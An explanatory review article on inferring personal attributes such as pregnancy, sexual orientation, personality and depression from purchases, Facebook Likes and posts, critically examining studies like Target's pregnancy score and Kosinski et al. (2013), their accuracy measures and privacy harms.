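# Inferring Personal Attributes from Social Media Data: Methods, Privacy Harms and Protections

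## What a digital footprint is and how a prediction is made from it

A digital footprint is the record that a person's online activity leaves, such as likes, posts, photographs, contacts and clicks. Some of it discloses facts directly, such as a birthday in a profile, a home town or a captioned photograph. The rest discloses little by itself, but it correlates with facts the person never stated, and a statistical model can use those correlations to predict them. This kind of prediction is usually called attribute inference.

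Hinds and Joinson (2018), in *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?*, found 327 studies that together inferred 14 attributes from online traces. Gender was included in 241 of the studies and age in 157, but only nine covered health, eight religion and seven sexual orientation. At that date, there was little research on several of the attributes that people have most reason to keep private.

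### Disclosed data and inferred data

Custers and Vrabec (2024), in *Tell me something new*, sort personal data by how the holder obtained them. A shop can get a customer's date of birth directly, by asking her, or indirectly, by buying it from a data broker, a company that trades in personal records. Her age counts as inferred data if the shop works it out from that date, but as disclosed data if she typed it into a form.

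Someone's age can be reliably worked out from their birth date, but most inferences are only probable. Some concern things the person could not have disclosed, such as their life expectancy. Under European law, an inference can count as personal data even if it is wrong. Custers and Vrabec give the example of a company database that lists John as female, an entry that is still personal data about John.

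Writers on the subject most often use an example from retail. Duhigg (2012), in the New York Times Magazine article *How Companies Learn Your Secrets*, described how Target, a US chain of discount department stores, tried to identify pregnant customers who had not told the company they were pregnant. Birth records are usually public, so retailers all learn about a new baby at the same time, and Target's marketers wanted to reach women months earlier, in the second trimester. Andrew Pole, a statistician at the company, studied women who had given their due dates when they joined Target's baby-shower registry, and looked at how their shopping changed as those dates approached. They bought more unscented lotion around the start of the second trimester, and more calcium, magnesium and zinc in the first 20 weeks. Pole used purchases of about 25 products to calculate a pregnancy score and estimate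 a due date. He then applied the score to every regular female shopper in the national database, including those who had never disclosed a pregnancy, and got a list of tens of thousands of women who were probably pregnant.

The article is famous for another passage, in which a man complains at a Target outside Minneapolis that his daughter, who is still in high school, has received coupons for cribs. He apologises by telephone some days later because she is in fact pregnant.

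The evidence for the model is good. Pole described it in a talk at an industry conference, *How Target Gets the Most out of Its Guest Data* (2010), and later explained it to Duhigg in interviews. According to a summary of the talk's video by Abbott Analytics, *Predictive Analytics World Had the Target Story First* (2012), the model added about 30% to the number of women whom Target knew or suspected to be pregnant. This figure includes women whom Target only suspected to be pregnant, and it doesn't show how many of those suspicions were correct.

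The evidence for the father's visit is poor. It comes from one unnamed employee, and nothing in the article links the daughter's coupons to Pole's score. Eric Siegel, who had booked Pole for the conference, called the link unsubstantiated in *Did Target Really Predict a Teen's Pregnancy?* (Piatetsky, 2014). Siegel also argued that a father should not have noticed a mailing based on the model, because Target hid its baby offers among unrelated ones. But by Duhigg's account, Target began hiding the offers only after some women had reacted badly to test mailings, which weakens this argument. *Target didn't figure out a teen girl was pregnant before her father* (2020), an essay in the AI Incident Database, makes the simpler objection that coupons mailed at random would also occasionally reach a pregnant teenager. Target told Duhigg that almost all of his statements contained inaccurate information,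 but declined to identify which.

Nobody outside Target has a figure for how often the model was right. The "87 percent" in Duhigg's article refers to a made-up shopper. Harford (2014), in *Big Data*, asked Kaiser Fung, a data analyst who had built similar systems for retailers, and Fung described "a huge false positive issue", meaning that many women who were not pregnant must have received the same coupons. Fung also offered a more mundane explanation for the disguise, which is that Target mixed its offers because it knew many recipients were not pregnant. The case is decent evidence that a large retailer built such a model and acted on it, but it provides almost no evidence about the model's accuracy.

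### From traces to a prediction

Predictions of this kind generally follow Pole's procedure, which *Predictive privacy* (Mühlhoff, 2023) describes as estimating hard-to-obtain information from easily obtained data. The steps are the same whether the data are purchases or, as in a 2013 study by Michal Kosinski and colleagues, Facebook Likes.

The analyst first collects traces and turns them into numbers, called features, in a large table with one row for each person and one column for each feature. For Likes, a column might stand for a single Facebook page and hold a 1 if the person liked it and a 0 otherwise. Posts become counts of words or of short letter sequences. A neural network can reduce a photograph to a list of numbers, and a list of friends can become the share of them who name a certain political party.

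Next the analyst needs some people whose answer is already on file, and fits a model to them. A common and simple model is logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight and converts the weighted sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ))

The x's are a person's features, the b's are the weights, and b₀ is a starting value that applies to everyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the starting value is −3, that buying unscented lotion adds 1 and that buying mineral supplements adds 1.5. A shopper who buys neither gets a probability of about 5%. Buying lotion alone raises it to 12%, and buying both raises it to 38%. Combining 25 purchases can produce a strong prediction even when each one is only weak evidence. Fitting the model means searching for the weights that make its probabilities best match the recorded answers.

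The analyst then applies the fitted weights to people whose answers are unknown, which turns a statement about a group into a statement about an individual. In an example from Custers and Vrabec, 55% of teenagers are gamers. Applying that figure to John, a teenager, produces a record that he is a gamer with a probability of 55%. Mühlhoff calls this step the prediction gap and regards it as a bet on a single case that the group's statistics do not by themselves justify.

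No one needs to understand why a feature works to use it in a prediction. *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy* (Solow-Niederman, 2022) points out that people therefore cannot anticipate which of their data need protecting, since seemingly irrelevant data can be predictive. For example, a customer may well think twice before joining a baby registry but is unlikely to do so before buying cotton balls, even though both can help predict pregnancy.

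Her caution would not help her much in any case. Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, use Target to illustrate the "tyranny of the minority". The registry members can only have been a tiny proportion of Target's customers, yet the due dates they shared gave the company a rule it could apply to all the others. The numbers are larger on a social network. Mühlhoff gives the example that if only a small percentage of Facebook's more than two billion users state their sexual orientation, the platform still has several million examples from which to estimate everyone else's. A user who leaves the field blank withholds one example out of millions, which has almost no effect on what the model can learn, and the platform can still apply the model to that user as well as to anyone else.

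Inference therefore differs from two earlier privacy threats, which Mühlhoff labels intrusion and re-identification. Intrusion means taking a confidential record. Re-identification means linking a pseudonymous account or record to a named person. Latanya Sweeney did this when she found the medical records of William Weld, then governor of Massachusetts, in hospital data on about 135,000 state employees and their dependants. The state had removed the names from the data. In both cases the sensitive fact was already recorded, whereas a predicted fact may not be recorded anywhere until the model produces it. The model can also learn from records that carry no names.

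### How researchers score a prediction

To show that a model works, researchers compare its predictions with ground truth, the values they treat as correct. Pole used the due dates on the registry. Other studies may use questionnaire results, medical records or profile fields. All of these sources can be wrong. If 5 of every 100 registry members had signed up on behalf of a friend, a flawless pregnancy detector would appear to be only 95% accurate.

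The comparison must also use people whose data was not used to fit the model, because a model with enough features can more or less memorise the data it was fitted on. Out of 10,000 people with known answers, researchers might fit the model on 9,000 and test it on the remaining 1,000. If it is right about 99% of the first group and 62% of the second, its accuracy is reported as 62%. They often repeat this ten times, holding out a different tenth of the people each time, and average the scores.

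For an attribute that a person either has or lacks, the percentage of correct predictions can mislead. If two shoppers in 100 are pregnant, a model that predicts that nobody is pregnant is right 98% of the time. Many studies instead report the AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that the model scores a random member of the group above a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. If two pregnant shoppers score 0.9 and 0.4 and two other shoppers score 0.6 and 0.1, the pregnant shopper scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. The AUC measures only ranking, and the share of people above a cut-off who have the attribute also depends on the base rate, which is the share of the population that has it.

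For attributes that come in degrees, such as age or extraversion, the usual measure is the correlation, r, between predicted and measured values:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²)

In this formula, x is a person's predicted value, y is the measured one, and the bars mark averages. The value of r runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation. If four people measure 1, 2, 3 and 4 on some scale and the model predicts 2, 1, 4 and 3, then r is 0.6. Predictions of 20, 10, 40 and 30 would also give 0.6, even though all four are far off, because r depends on how closely the two sets of values rise and fall together, not on their size. The square of r is the share of the variation between people that the predictions account for, which is 36% when r is 0.6.

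Held-out testing does not show how well a model works on people who conceal an attribute, because the test group and the training group are both drawn from people who disclosed it. Men who state on their profile that they are gay may like different pages from gay men who conceal it, so a model can do well on the first group and badly on the second. More data of the same kind would not fix this. Harford recalls that the Literary Digest, a US magazine, collected 2.4 million replies to a postal poll in 1936 and forecast that Alfred Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt 55–41. Roosevelt won 61–37. The forecast was wrong because the people on the mailing list, and those of them who replied, were not typical voters. Barocas and Nissenbaum's argument also depends on how representative the sample is, since they hold that withholding consent loses its value as the consenting group approaches a representative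 sample. How close real groups of volunteers come to that is an empirical question, and the answer will vary by attribute.

Predictions can also become less accurate over time. Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of influenza from search terms, worked for several winters and then overstated the number of cases by almost a factor of two. One explanation Harford reports is that alarming news coverage had led healthy people to search for information about flu.

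### Who can make the inference

Predictions depend on the data available to whoever makes them, and platforms have the most. In December 2020 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered nine social media and video companies, including Facebook, YouTube, Twitter and ByteDance, to describe their data practices. The resulting staff report, *A Look Behind the Screens* (2024), found that many of them collected data on what people did elsewhere on the internet as well as on their own services, including data on some people who had no account. Some of this data came from tracking code embedded in other websites. Data brokers supplied more, including household income, location and interests. The companies often could not list all the data points they held. Platforms also have the best training data, because millions of their users fill in profile fields, which can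 serve as ground truth for predictions about users who don't.

A third party with bulk data has a copy of some of this data, or a different collection. Acxiom, one of the largest data brokers, claims to have files on 2.5 billion people, with about 11,000 attributes, according to Custers and Vrabec. App developers, advertisers and academic groups can also hold bulk data. Target had its own sales records and could buy data on customers' job histories, political leanings and the topics they discussed online. Such a party may know things that the platform does not, like what someone bought in a shop, but it generally can't continuously track what each user clicks on and reads inside the service. Solow-Niederman argues that privacy law takes too little account of cases where one organisation collects the data and another draws the inferences.

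A stranger, a former partner or an employer looking up an applicant sees only a person's public pages, which contain posts, photographs, a short biography and perhaps a list of friends or followers. They cannot see the person's clicks or private messages. Until recently, to predict personal attributes with a model, they also had to collect a training set from other people's public pages and fit the model to it, which kept out most people without technical skills. A large language model removes that requirement because it has already been trained on very large amounts of text and can answer questions about new text without further training.

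Published research relies mostly on what a stranger can see, because public posts are the easiest data for academics to get. Of the 134 social media papers on gender that Hinds and Joinson counted, 106 used Twitter and seven used Facebook. A platform has those public posts and much more data, so accuracy figures from public posts probably understate how well it could predict the same attribute, though outsiders have few ways to check.

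## Predicting traits from Facebook Likes

In 2013, a Facebook user's Likes were public by default, so a stranger could read them as easily as Facebook could. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) tested how much a simple model could predict from them. Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell worked at the University of Cambridge's Psychometrics Centre, and Thore Graepel at Microsoft Research. Other researchers have since rerun the predictions on larger versions of the same data.

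### From a table of Likes to a prediction

Everyone in the study had used myPersonality, a Facebook app that Stillwell released in 2007. It gave users a personality questionnaire, showed them their scores and let them donate their profile data to research. Kosinski and colleagues took 58,466 volunteers from the United States and arranged their Likes in a table of zeros and ones, with a column for each of 55,814 liked items. The mean number of Likes per user was 170, but the median was 68, because a minority liked a great many pages. About 10 million cells, or 0.3% of the table, held a 1.

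Fitting a separate weight for each of 55,814 columns is difficult when some of the attributes have only a few hundred known answers. The researchers therefore compressed the table first, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition (SVD). It finds patterns of pages that the same people tend to like. Each pattern, or component, assigns a weight to every page, and a user's score on the component is the sum of the weights of the pages that the user liked. In symbols, the table A becomes

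A ≈ UₖΣₖVₖᵀ

where Vₖ holds the page weights, UₖΣₖ holds the users' scores, and k is the number of components the analyst keeps. No other set of k components can rebuild the original table with a smaller squared error. Kosinski and colleagues kept 100, so 100 numbers replaced each user's 55,814 zeros and ones. For sexual orientation, drug use and parental separation, where they had fewer known answers, they kept 30.

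They then used the component scores to predict each attribute, with linear regression for quantities such as age and logistic regression for attributes with two values. They tested the models on one tenth of the users at a time, after fitting them on the rest.

An invented example with four users and four pages is small enough to work through by hand. All the users except Cara have given their age.

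| | Opera house | Art museum | Comedy show | Skateboard brand | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 44 |
| Cara | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ? |
| Dan | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 20 |

SVD of the sixteen zeros and ones gives four components, and the two strongest have these weights:

| | Opera house | Art museum | Comedy show | Skateboard brand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First component | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
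| Second component | 0.60 | 0.37 | −0.37 | −0.60 |

The first component mostly reflects how many pages a person likes. The second contrasts the opera end of the table with the skateboard end, and it comes entirely from who liked what, since the ages played no part in calculating it. Ann's score on the second component is 0.60 + 0.37 = 0.97, Ben's is 0.60 and Dan's is −0.97. Their scores on the first are 0.97, 1.57 and 0.97. Fitting a linear regression to the three known ages gives

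predicted age = 35.4 − 0.45 × (first score) + 15.4 × (second score)

Cara scores 0.60 + 0.60 + 0.37 = 1.57 on the first component and 0.37 − 0.37 − 0.60 = −0.60 on the second, so her predicted age is a little over 25. For a yes-or-no attribute, the same scores would go into the logistic formula. Three weights can fit any three ages perfectly, so this example illustrates the arithmetic but can't show how accurate the method is.

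Predicting traits from Likes does not require compressing the data first. Clark and Provost (2016), in *Matrix-Factorization-Based Dimensionality Reduction in the Predictive Modeling Process*, repeated the predictions on a larger version of the myPersonality data (211,018 users) and got AUCs very close to the original ones. They also found that logistic regression on the raw Likes generally did best, provided that the analyst carefully tuned a penalty on large weights. The similar AUCs are good evidence that the original calculations were sound, but weaker evidence about Facebook users in general, because the people in both studies came from the same app.

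### What the model could predict

The scores varied widely between attributes. The researchers also had known answers for more people on some attributes than on others, and they obtained those answers in different ways.

| Attribute | Sample | Source of the answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American or Caucasian | 7,000 users, 13% of them in neither group | Researchers looked at profile pictures | AUC 0.95 |
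| Gender | 57,505 | Profile | AUC 0.93 |
| Gay or straight, men | 4.3% labelled gay | Profile | AUC 0.88 |
| Democrat or Republican | 9,752 | Profile | AUC 0.85 |
| Christian or Muslim | 18,833 | Profile | AUC 0.82 |
| Gay or straight, women | 2.4% labelled gay | Profile | AUC 0.75 |
| Parents together until user was 21 | 766 | Survey | AUC 0.60 |
| Age | 52,700 | Profile | r = 0.75 |
| Openness | 54,373 | Questionnaire | r = 0.43 |
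| Extraversion | 54,373 | Questionnaire | r = 0.40 |
| Intelligence | 1,350 | Reasoning test | r = 0.39 |
| Satisfaction with life | 2,340 | Questionnaire | r = 0.17 |

Openness and extraversion are two of the traits in the Big Five, the standard model of personality. The other three are conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism. Openness is roughly a person's appetite for new ideas and experiences. A correlation of 0.43 means that the predictions account for about 18% of the variation in openness. The correlations for the other three traits were lower, at 0.30 or less.

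Sinan Aral, who studies social networks, thought the methods were sound but was less impressed by the results. In NYU Stern's *Prof. Sinan Aral weighs in on new research on Facebook likes* (2013), he pointed out that the model did best on somewhat obvious traits such as gender, age and race, and that the researchers had not compared it with any other method. Without that comparison, it is hard to know how much Likes reveal beyond what an observer could guess.

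In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) used Likes and status updates to predict the incomes of 2,623 Americans, a sample chosen to match the national income distribution. The correlation between predicted and actual incomes was 0.43. Adding the Facebook data to a set of socio-demographic variables explained a further 6 to 16% of the variation in income.

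The 2013 results were weaker for personality, and an outside rerun produced similar figures. Omelianenko (2017), in *Applying Deep Machine Learning for Psycho-Demographic Profiling of Internet Users*, started with a public sample of 110,728 myPersonality users, kept the 19,742 who had enough Likes, and got an AUC of 0.94 for gender and a correlation of 0.44 for openness. A small neural network raised the correlation for openness to 0.51, but those for the other four traits stayed below 0.37. Omelianenko concluded that an accurate psychological profile from Likes alone was not yet feasible. These personality correlations are typical of the field. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a meta-analysis by Azucar and colleagues in which correlations for the Big Five ranged from 0.29 to 0.40 across several kinds of social media data.

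Omelianenko's AUC for political party was 0.68, far below the original 0.85, probably because many users in the public sample had no recorded party and Omelianenko filled the gaps with statistical estimates before fitting the model. Clark and Provost did not do this, and their results were close to the originals.

### What the 88% means

The University of Cambridge said in a press release that the models had "proved 88% accurate for determining male sexuality". The BBC's *Facebook 'likes' predict personality* repeated the phrase almost word for word, and Towle (2013) said in the headline of *Facebook 'Likes' Can Be Used to Correctly Predict if You're Gay* that the prediction was correct 88 percent of the time. The paper's own abstract is easy to read this way, since it reports correct discrimination "in 88% of cases".

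A "case" here is a pair of men, one gay and one straight, and the model is right if it gives the gay man the higher score. Outside a test, people don't come in such pairs. This measure also differs from the share of individual men the model classifies correctly. Only 4.3% of the men in this sample counted as gay, so a model that called every man straight would be right 95.7% of the time but have an AUC of 0.5.

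An AUC of 0.88 means that, on average, a gay man scored higher than 88% of the straight men. In a group of 1,000 men with the sample's proportions, about 115 of the 957 straight men would still score above him, so a list of the highest scorers would include many straight men.

### Why hiding the obvious Likes does little

Some of the strongest predictors were easy to understand. Liking the No H8 Campaign, which supports gay rights, was a good predictor that a man was gay. Others had no obvious connection to the attribute. The best known of these is liking "Curly Fries", which was among the best predictors of high intelligence.

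A cautious user could avoid the first kind, but Kosinski and colleagues found that fewer than 5% of the people labelled gay were connected with explicitly gay groups. The model had to rely mostly on popular pages that are each only slightly informative, such as those for Britney Spears or the television series Desperate Housewives. If the 5% figure also holds for men alone, then even if the model had ranked every one of those men perfectly, it would have needed an AUC of about 0.87 on the other 95% to reach 0.88 overall.

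Removing a Like changes a prediction more when the user has few Likes. If Cara in the example removed her Like for the skateboard brand, her two remaining Likes would cancel out on the second component, and her predicted age would rise from 25 to about 35. Someone with 170 Likes would have to remove many more to change the prediction as much, and know which ones mattered.

To measure how accuracy depends on the amount of data, the researchers took 500 users with at least 300 Likes each and made predictions from random subsets of 1 to 300 Likes. A single random Like gave results somewhat better than chance, and each further Like improved accuracy by a smaller amount. Half of the volunteers in the main sample had 68 Likes or fewer, so the headline scores average over many people on whom the model had little data and a smaller number on whom it had a lot. A later study by the same group used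 a similar curve to argue that computers judge personality better than friends do, with 70 Likes enough to beat a friend or roommate, according to the University of Cambridge.

### Whose answers the model learned

The volunteers had chosen to take a personality quiz on Facebook and then donate their data. Their average age was 25.6, 62% were women, and 65% of those with a recorded political view were liberal. The Cambridge Psychometrics Centre argues that they had good reason to answer honestly because their only reward was feedback on their own scores. That is a fair argument for the quality of the questionnaire data, but it doesn't make the sample typical.

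The labels for sexual orientation are a more serious problem. The researchers took them from the "Interested in" profile field, counting users as gay if they listed only their own sex and as straight if they listed the opposite sex. Users who left the field blank had no label. A gay man who wrote "women" to keep his family from knowing was counted as straight, and if the model scored him as gay, the test recorded an error. The 0.88 therefore measures how well Likes separate openly gay men from men who say they are straight. The study has no direct evidence on men who have not come out.

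Kosinski and colleagues measured all five traits with only 20 questions. When the same people took the questionnaire twice, their openness scores correlated at just 0.50, a figure called the test–retest reliability. The model's predictions correlated with openness scores at 0.43, which is close to that, and the researchers concluded that Likes are roughly as informative about openness as the test score itself. This is true of this test, but the test was a poor one. For the other traits, the model's correlations were only about half the questionnaire's test–retest reliability.

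Noise in the questionnaire also lowers the model's measured correlation, because no model can predict random error. If the errors are random and the trait itself is stable, a test with a reliability of 0.50 can correlate with people's true openness at no more than √0.50, or about 0.71. Dividing the raw correlation of 0.43 by 0.71 gives an estimated correlation of 0.61 between the predictions and true openness. The low reliability therefore makes the model look too good in comparison with the questionnaire, but the raw correlation probably understates how much Likes reveal.

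### What became of the myPersonality data

Six million people took a myPersonality questionnaire before the app closed in 2012, and about 40% of them donated their Facebook data. Stillwell and Kosinski (2015) say on the myPersonality Project website that they shared anonymised data with other academics for non-commercial research. According to Varsity, a Cambridge student newspaper, about 280 people at nearly 150 institutions registered for access. One of them was Alexander Kogan, who later worked with the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Stillwell and Kosinski say the university asked him to delete the data in 2014.

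The controls on this sharing failed at least once. A professor at an American university put a login for the data in a file meant for students and left it on GitHub, a public website for sharing code. New Scientist magazine reported in May 2018 that this had left the data open to outsiders for four years. The records had no names, but the magazine judged that "deanonymizing would not be hard", according to Newsweek's *Facebook Data*. Stillwell and Kosinski say they closed the account once they learned of the exposed login, and that nothing similar had happened in nine years of collaborations. They stopped sharing the data in April 2018, citing the growing workload.

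Facebook suspended the myPersonality app that April and banned it in August, according to Fleishman (2018) in *Facebook Bans Second App Ever Over Privacy Issues as Cambridge Analytica Fallout*. Archibong (2018), in *An Update on Our App Investigation*, wrote that Facebook banned it because myPersonality had refused an audit and had shared information with researchers and companies "with only limited protections in place". Facebook would tell roughly 4 million people that their information might have been misused, though Archibong described no case of misuse and reported no evidence that the app had collected data about users' friends.

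The BBC's *Facebook bans second Cambridge psychometric quiz app* reported that Stillwell denied refusing an audit and called it "odd" for Facebook to profess surprise at research it had known about for years. The two sides also disagree about whether companies received data. Stillwell and Kosinski say they never shared any for a commercial purpose, and Archibong names no company in his post, so an outsider cannot settle the dispute. It seems clear that data people donated for research, some of it for a study that warned about privacy, became accessible to anyone who found the login.

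### Whether the links last

A person's Likes build up over years, so whether the old ones still carry information matters for privacy. Marengo and Settanni (2024), in *Examining the Postdictive Validity of Self-Report Big Five Personality Traits*, studied 601 Italian adults who had used Likes for at least ten years. Participants took a ten-question personality test in 2018, and the researchers compared their answers with their Likes from each of the ten years up to then. They sorted 434,252 pages into Facebook's categories, such as "Musician/band", and used a statistical method to group the categories into 20 topics.

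The links were weak. Extraversion had an average correlation of 0.12 with liking nightclubs and entertainment, and openness had an average correlation of 0.11 with liking the arts. Agreeableness and neuroticism had no average correlation as large as 0.10 with any topic. Conscientiousness had the most correlations that large, all negative, and the largest was −0.15 with musicians and other entertainers. Each topic score is a count of Likes, and conscientious people gave fewer Likes overall, which by itself would lower their scores on every topic, so this correlation may have little to do with music. These figures cannot be compared with the 0.43 reported in 2013, which came from combining 100 components in one model, because Marengo and Settanni looked at one topic at a time and fitted no predictive model.

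They describe the correlations as remarkably stable over the decade, with the partial exception of openness, which correlated more strongly with Likes from the most recent years than with those from eight or nine years earlier. But their test for change was not very sensitive. With 601 people and a correction for 45 comparisons between years, two correlations must differ by roughly 0.19 to count as different. A correlation could therefore fall from 0.15 to zero without the test detecting it. The study is reasonable evidence that old Likes keep some connection with personality, but much weaker evidence that the connection doesn't fade.

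It also leaves open whether a model fitted to Likes from 2012 would still work on Likes from today. A page's audience can change, and grouping pages into broad categories hides such changes. An outsider would now struggle to find out, because Facebook has removed much of what the 2013 study used. Stillwell and Kosinski say that Facebook made page Likes private by default soon after their paper came out. In 2021 it dropped the Like button from its redesigned public pages in favour of followers, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2021). The "Interested in", political and religious fields, which had supplied the labels, were due to disappear from profiles on 1 December 2022, according to Fox Business' *Facebook to remove religious and political views, 'interested in' information from profiles* (2022). Le and Lin's *Platform Evolution* (2025) announced that the Like button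 on other companies' websites would end on 10 February 2026.

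## Predicting traits and illness from posted words and photographs

Facebook has hidden most of the Likes that Kosinski and colleagues used, but many people's posts and profile pictures are still public. These take more work to use because an analyst has to decide what to count in a sentence or a face, whereas a Like is already a one or a zero.

### Two ways of counting words

Psychologists were counting words long before social media existed. They group related words into lists, and a program calculates what share of a person's words falls on each list. The most widely used set of lists is Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), whose 2007 version had 64 categories, including articles, past-tense verbs, family and anger. Human judges decided which words belonged in each category. If someone has written 4,000 words and 60 of them are on a list of sad words, their sadness score is 1.5%.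 The analyst then fits a model to these scores, as with Likes.

A fixed word list contains only what its compilers thought of. *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media* (Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of "hug", which an earlier study of 406 bloggers had linked to agreeableness. LIWC would have missed the word because it has no category for physical affection. A list can also misclassify words outside the setting its compilers had in mind. "Crude" is usually negative in a student essay, but not in a report on crude oil.

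The alternative that Schwartz and colleagues used is called open vocabulary, because the words come from the posts themselves. A program first splits the posts into words, keeping emoticons whole, and counts every word and every phrase of two or three words. Most neighbouring words are together by accident, so the program keeps only phrases whose words occur together much more often than chance would produce. The measure for this is pointwise mutual information, which for a two-word phrase is

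PMI = log [ p(phrase) / (p(first word) × p(second word)) ]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "happy" makes up 2 words in every 1,000 and "birthday" 1 in every 1,000. They would appear side by side by chance about twice in a million words. If "happy birthday" actually occurs 500 times in a million, the ratio is 250 and the phrase stays. Schwartz and colleagues also dropped words and phrases that fewer than 1% of their volunteers had used, which left 24,530.

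They then grouped words into 2,000 topics with a method called latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which looks for words that tend to turn up in the same messages. One topic consisted of the days of the week, although the program had no information about what the words meant. A word can belong to several topics in different degrees, and a person's score on a topic is

p(topic | person) = Σ p(topic | word) × p(word | person)

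If "semester" makes up 1% of a student's words and belongs 80% to a topic about college, it adds 0.8 percentage points to her score on that topic. If "register" makes up 0.4% of her words and belongs 50% to the topic, it adds another 0.2.

The posts came from myPersonality, the same app that had supplied the Likes. Schwartz and colleagues kept the 74,859 volunteers who used mainly English, were under 65, had stated their age and gender, and had written at least 1,000 words. Together they had posted 15.4 million status updates. On average, the volunteers were 23 years old and had written about 4,100 words, and 62% of the volunteers were women. The researchers fitted their models on three quarters of the volunteers and tested them on the rest.

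| Attribute | LIWC categories only | Words, phrases and topics |
|---|---|---|
| Gender (share correct) | 78.4% | 91.9% |
| Age | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Extraversion | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Agreeableness | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Neuroticism | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Openness | 0.29 | 0.42 |

All the figures except those for gender are on the scale of a correlation. The open vocabulary did better on every attribute, and adding the LIWC categories to it did not improve the results. For comparison, a model that classified everyone as a woman would have been 62% accurate.

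The results for extraversion and openness are almost identical to the 0.40 and 0.43 that Kosinski and colleagues got from Likes. Both sets of volunteers came from the same app and took the same kind of questionnaire, so the match isn't independent confirmation. It does suggest that an analyst would predict personality little better by switching from one kind of data to the other.

Some of the links were obvious, such as people who live at high elevations writing about the mountains. Others were less so. Volunteers high in neuroticism used "sick of" and "depressed" more than others, those low in it wrote more about church, holidays and sport, and introverts wrote more about Japanese comics and cartoons. Finding such links takes a lot of data. When Schwartz and colleagues reran the gender analysis on random subsets of their volunteers, they found no significant correlations with 50 people,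 seven with 500, and 13,152 with 50,000.

An open vocabulary doesn't always predict better than a fixed word list. *Head versus heart*, a study that predicted depression and loneliness scores from Facebook posts, found a correlation with depression of 0.28 for LIWC, 0.27 for topics and only 0.21 for words and phrases. Age and gender alone reached 0.25. BERT, a neural network that represents each word according to the words around it, did best at 0.31. Schwartz and colleagues had recommended fixed lists for small samples, where a model with thousands of features easily fits noise. The choice of method therefore depends on how much text and how many known answers the analyst has.

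### Depression in a year of tweets

Timing matters when predicting an illness because, unlike gender, an illness starts at some point. A model that identifies people before they know they are ill would be more useful to a doctor than one that recognises people who already know and perhaps write about it. It would also be more intrusive if anyone else used it.

De Choudhury, Gamon and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting Depression via Social Media*, set out to do the second. They paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, 90 cents each to fill in two depression questionnaires and answer questions about their history. Of the 1,583 people who took part, 637 shared a Twitter username. The researchers removed careless answers and kept 476 people who reported a diagnosis of depression with an onset between September 2011 and June 2012. They used scores on one of the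 questionnaires, which asks about symptoms in the past week, to divide these people into a depressed group of 171 and a comparison group of 305.

For the depressed group, De Choudhury and colleagues collected all tweets from the year before the reported onset. They measured how much and at what hours each person posted, the emotional tone and style of their words, mentions of antidepressants, and their network of replies. The best model was right about 70% of the time, while labeling everyone "not depressed" would have been right 64% of the time. The model identified 63% of the depressed group, and 74% of the people it flagged belonged to that group.

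That is a modest gain, and the model may not have been forecasting anything. The depressed group's frequent words in the year before onset included "antidepressant", "therapy", "doses" and "150mg". The researchers had selected people with at least two depressive episodes, so some of them were probably in treatment before their reported onset date. Participants also reported these dates from memory.

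The two groups' tweets also came from different periods. The comparison group's year of tweets ended when they took the survey, in September or October 2012, but the depressed group's ended at onset, at least three months before the survey and often longer. Anything that changed on Twitter in between could have helped the model tell the groups apart. But the comparison group seems to have included people with a past diagnosis, which would have made the groups harder to distinguish. The study is stronger evidence that depressed people tweet differently than it is that tweets can be used to predict depression before onset.

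### Facebook posts and medical records

A medical record gives a firmer date. Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records*, asked patients at the emergency department of a large city hospital to share both their records and their past Facebook posts. Of the 683 patients they studied, 114 had a diagnosis of depression on file. For these patients, the researchers discarded everything posted after the diagnosis first appeared. They matched each one with five patients without a depression diagnosis and cut off those patients' posts at the same date. This corrects the mismatch in the Twitter study. It also means that one in six patients in the sample had a depression diagnosis, which is close to the rate in the population.

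A model that used words, two-word phrases and 200 topics had an AUC of 0.69. Demographics alone gave 0.57, and the length and frequency of posts gave 0.59. Adding either to the first model made no real difference.

Eichstaedt and colleagues tested how early the signal appears by taking the 307 patients who had posted at least 20 words in each of seven six-month windows before the diagnosis and making a separate prediction from each window. Posts from the last six months before the diagnosis gave an AUC of 0.72. Posts from nine to three months before it gave an AUC of 0.62, still clearly above chance. Accuracy tended to be lower the further back the posts went, and the researchers claim a significant prediction only up to about three months ahead.

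The later event this study predicts is a diagnosis entered in one hospital system's records. Eichstaedt and colleagues stress that depression often goes undiagnosed for a long time, and a patient may also have been diagnosed elsewhere first. Many of the 114 were probably already depressed when they wrote the posts. The rise in accuracy over the final months would be expected if the model detects symptoms that later lead people to see a doctor. This is closer to noticing an illness before a doctor does than to predicting one in a healthy person, though it could still be valuable for screening.

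The strongest topic in the future patients' posts was hospitals, pain and surgery, which is consistent with people with depression visiting emergency departments more often. The future patients also wrote more about tears and loneliness and used "I", "me" and "my" more. The depressed group on Twitter had also used more first-person pronouns, and a meta-analysis cited by Eichstaedt and colleagues found a small but consistent correlation of 0.13 between such pronouns and depression.

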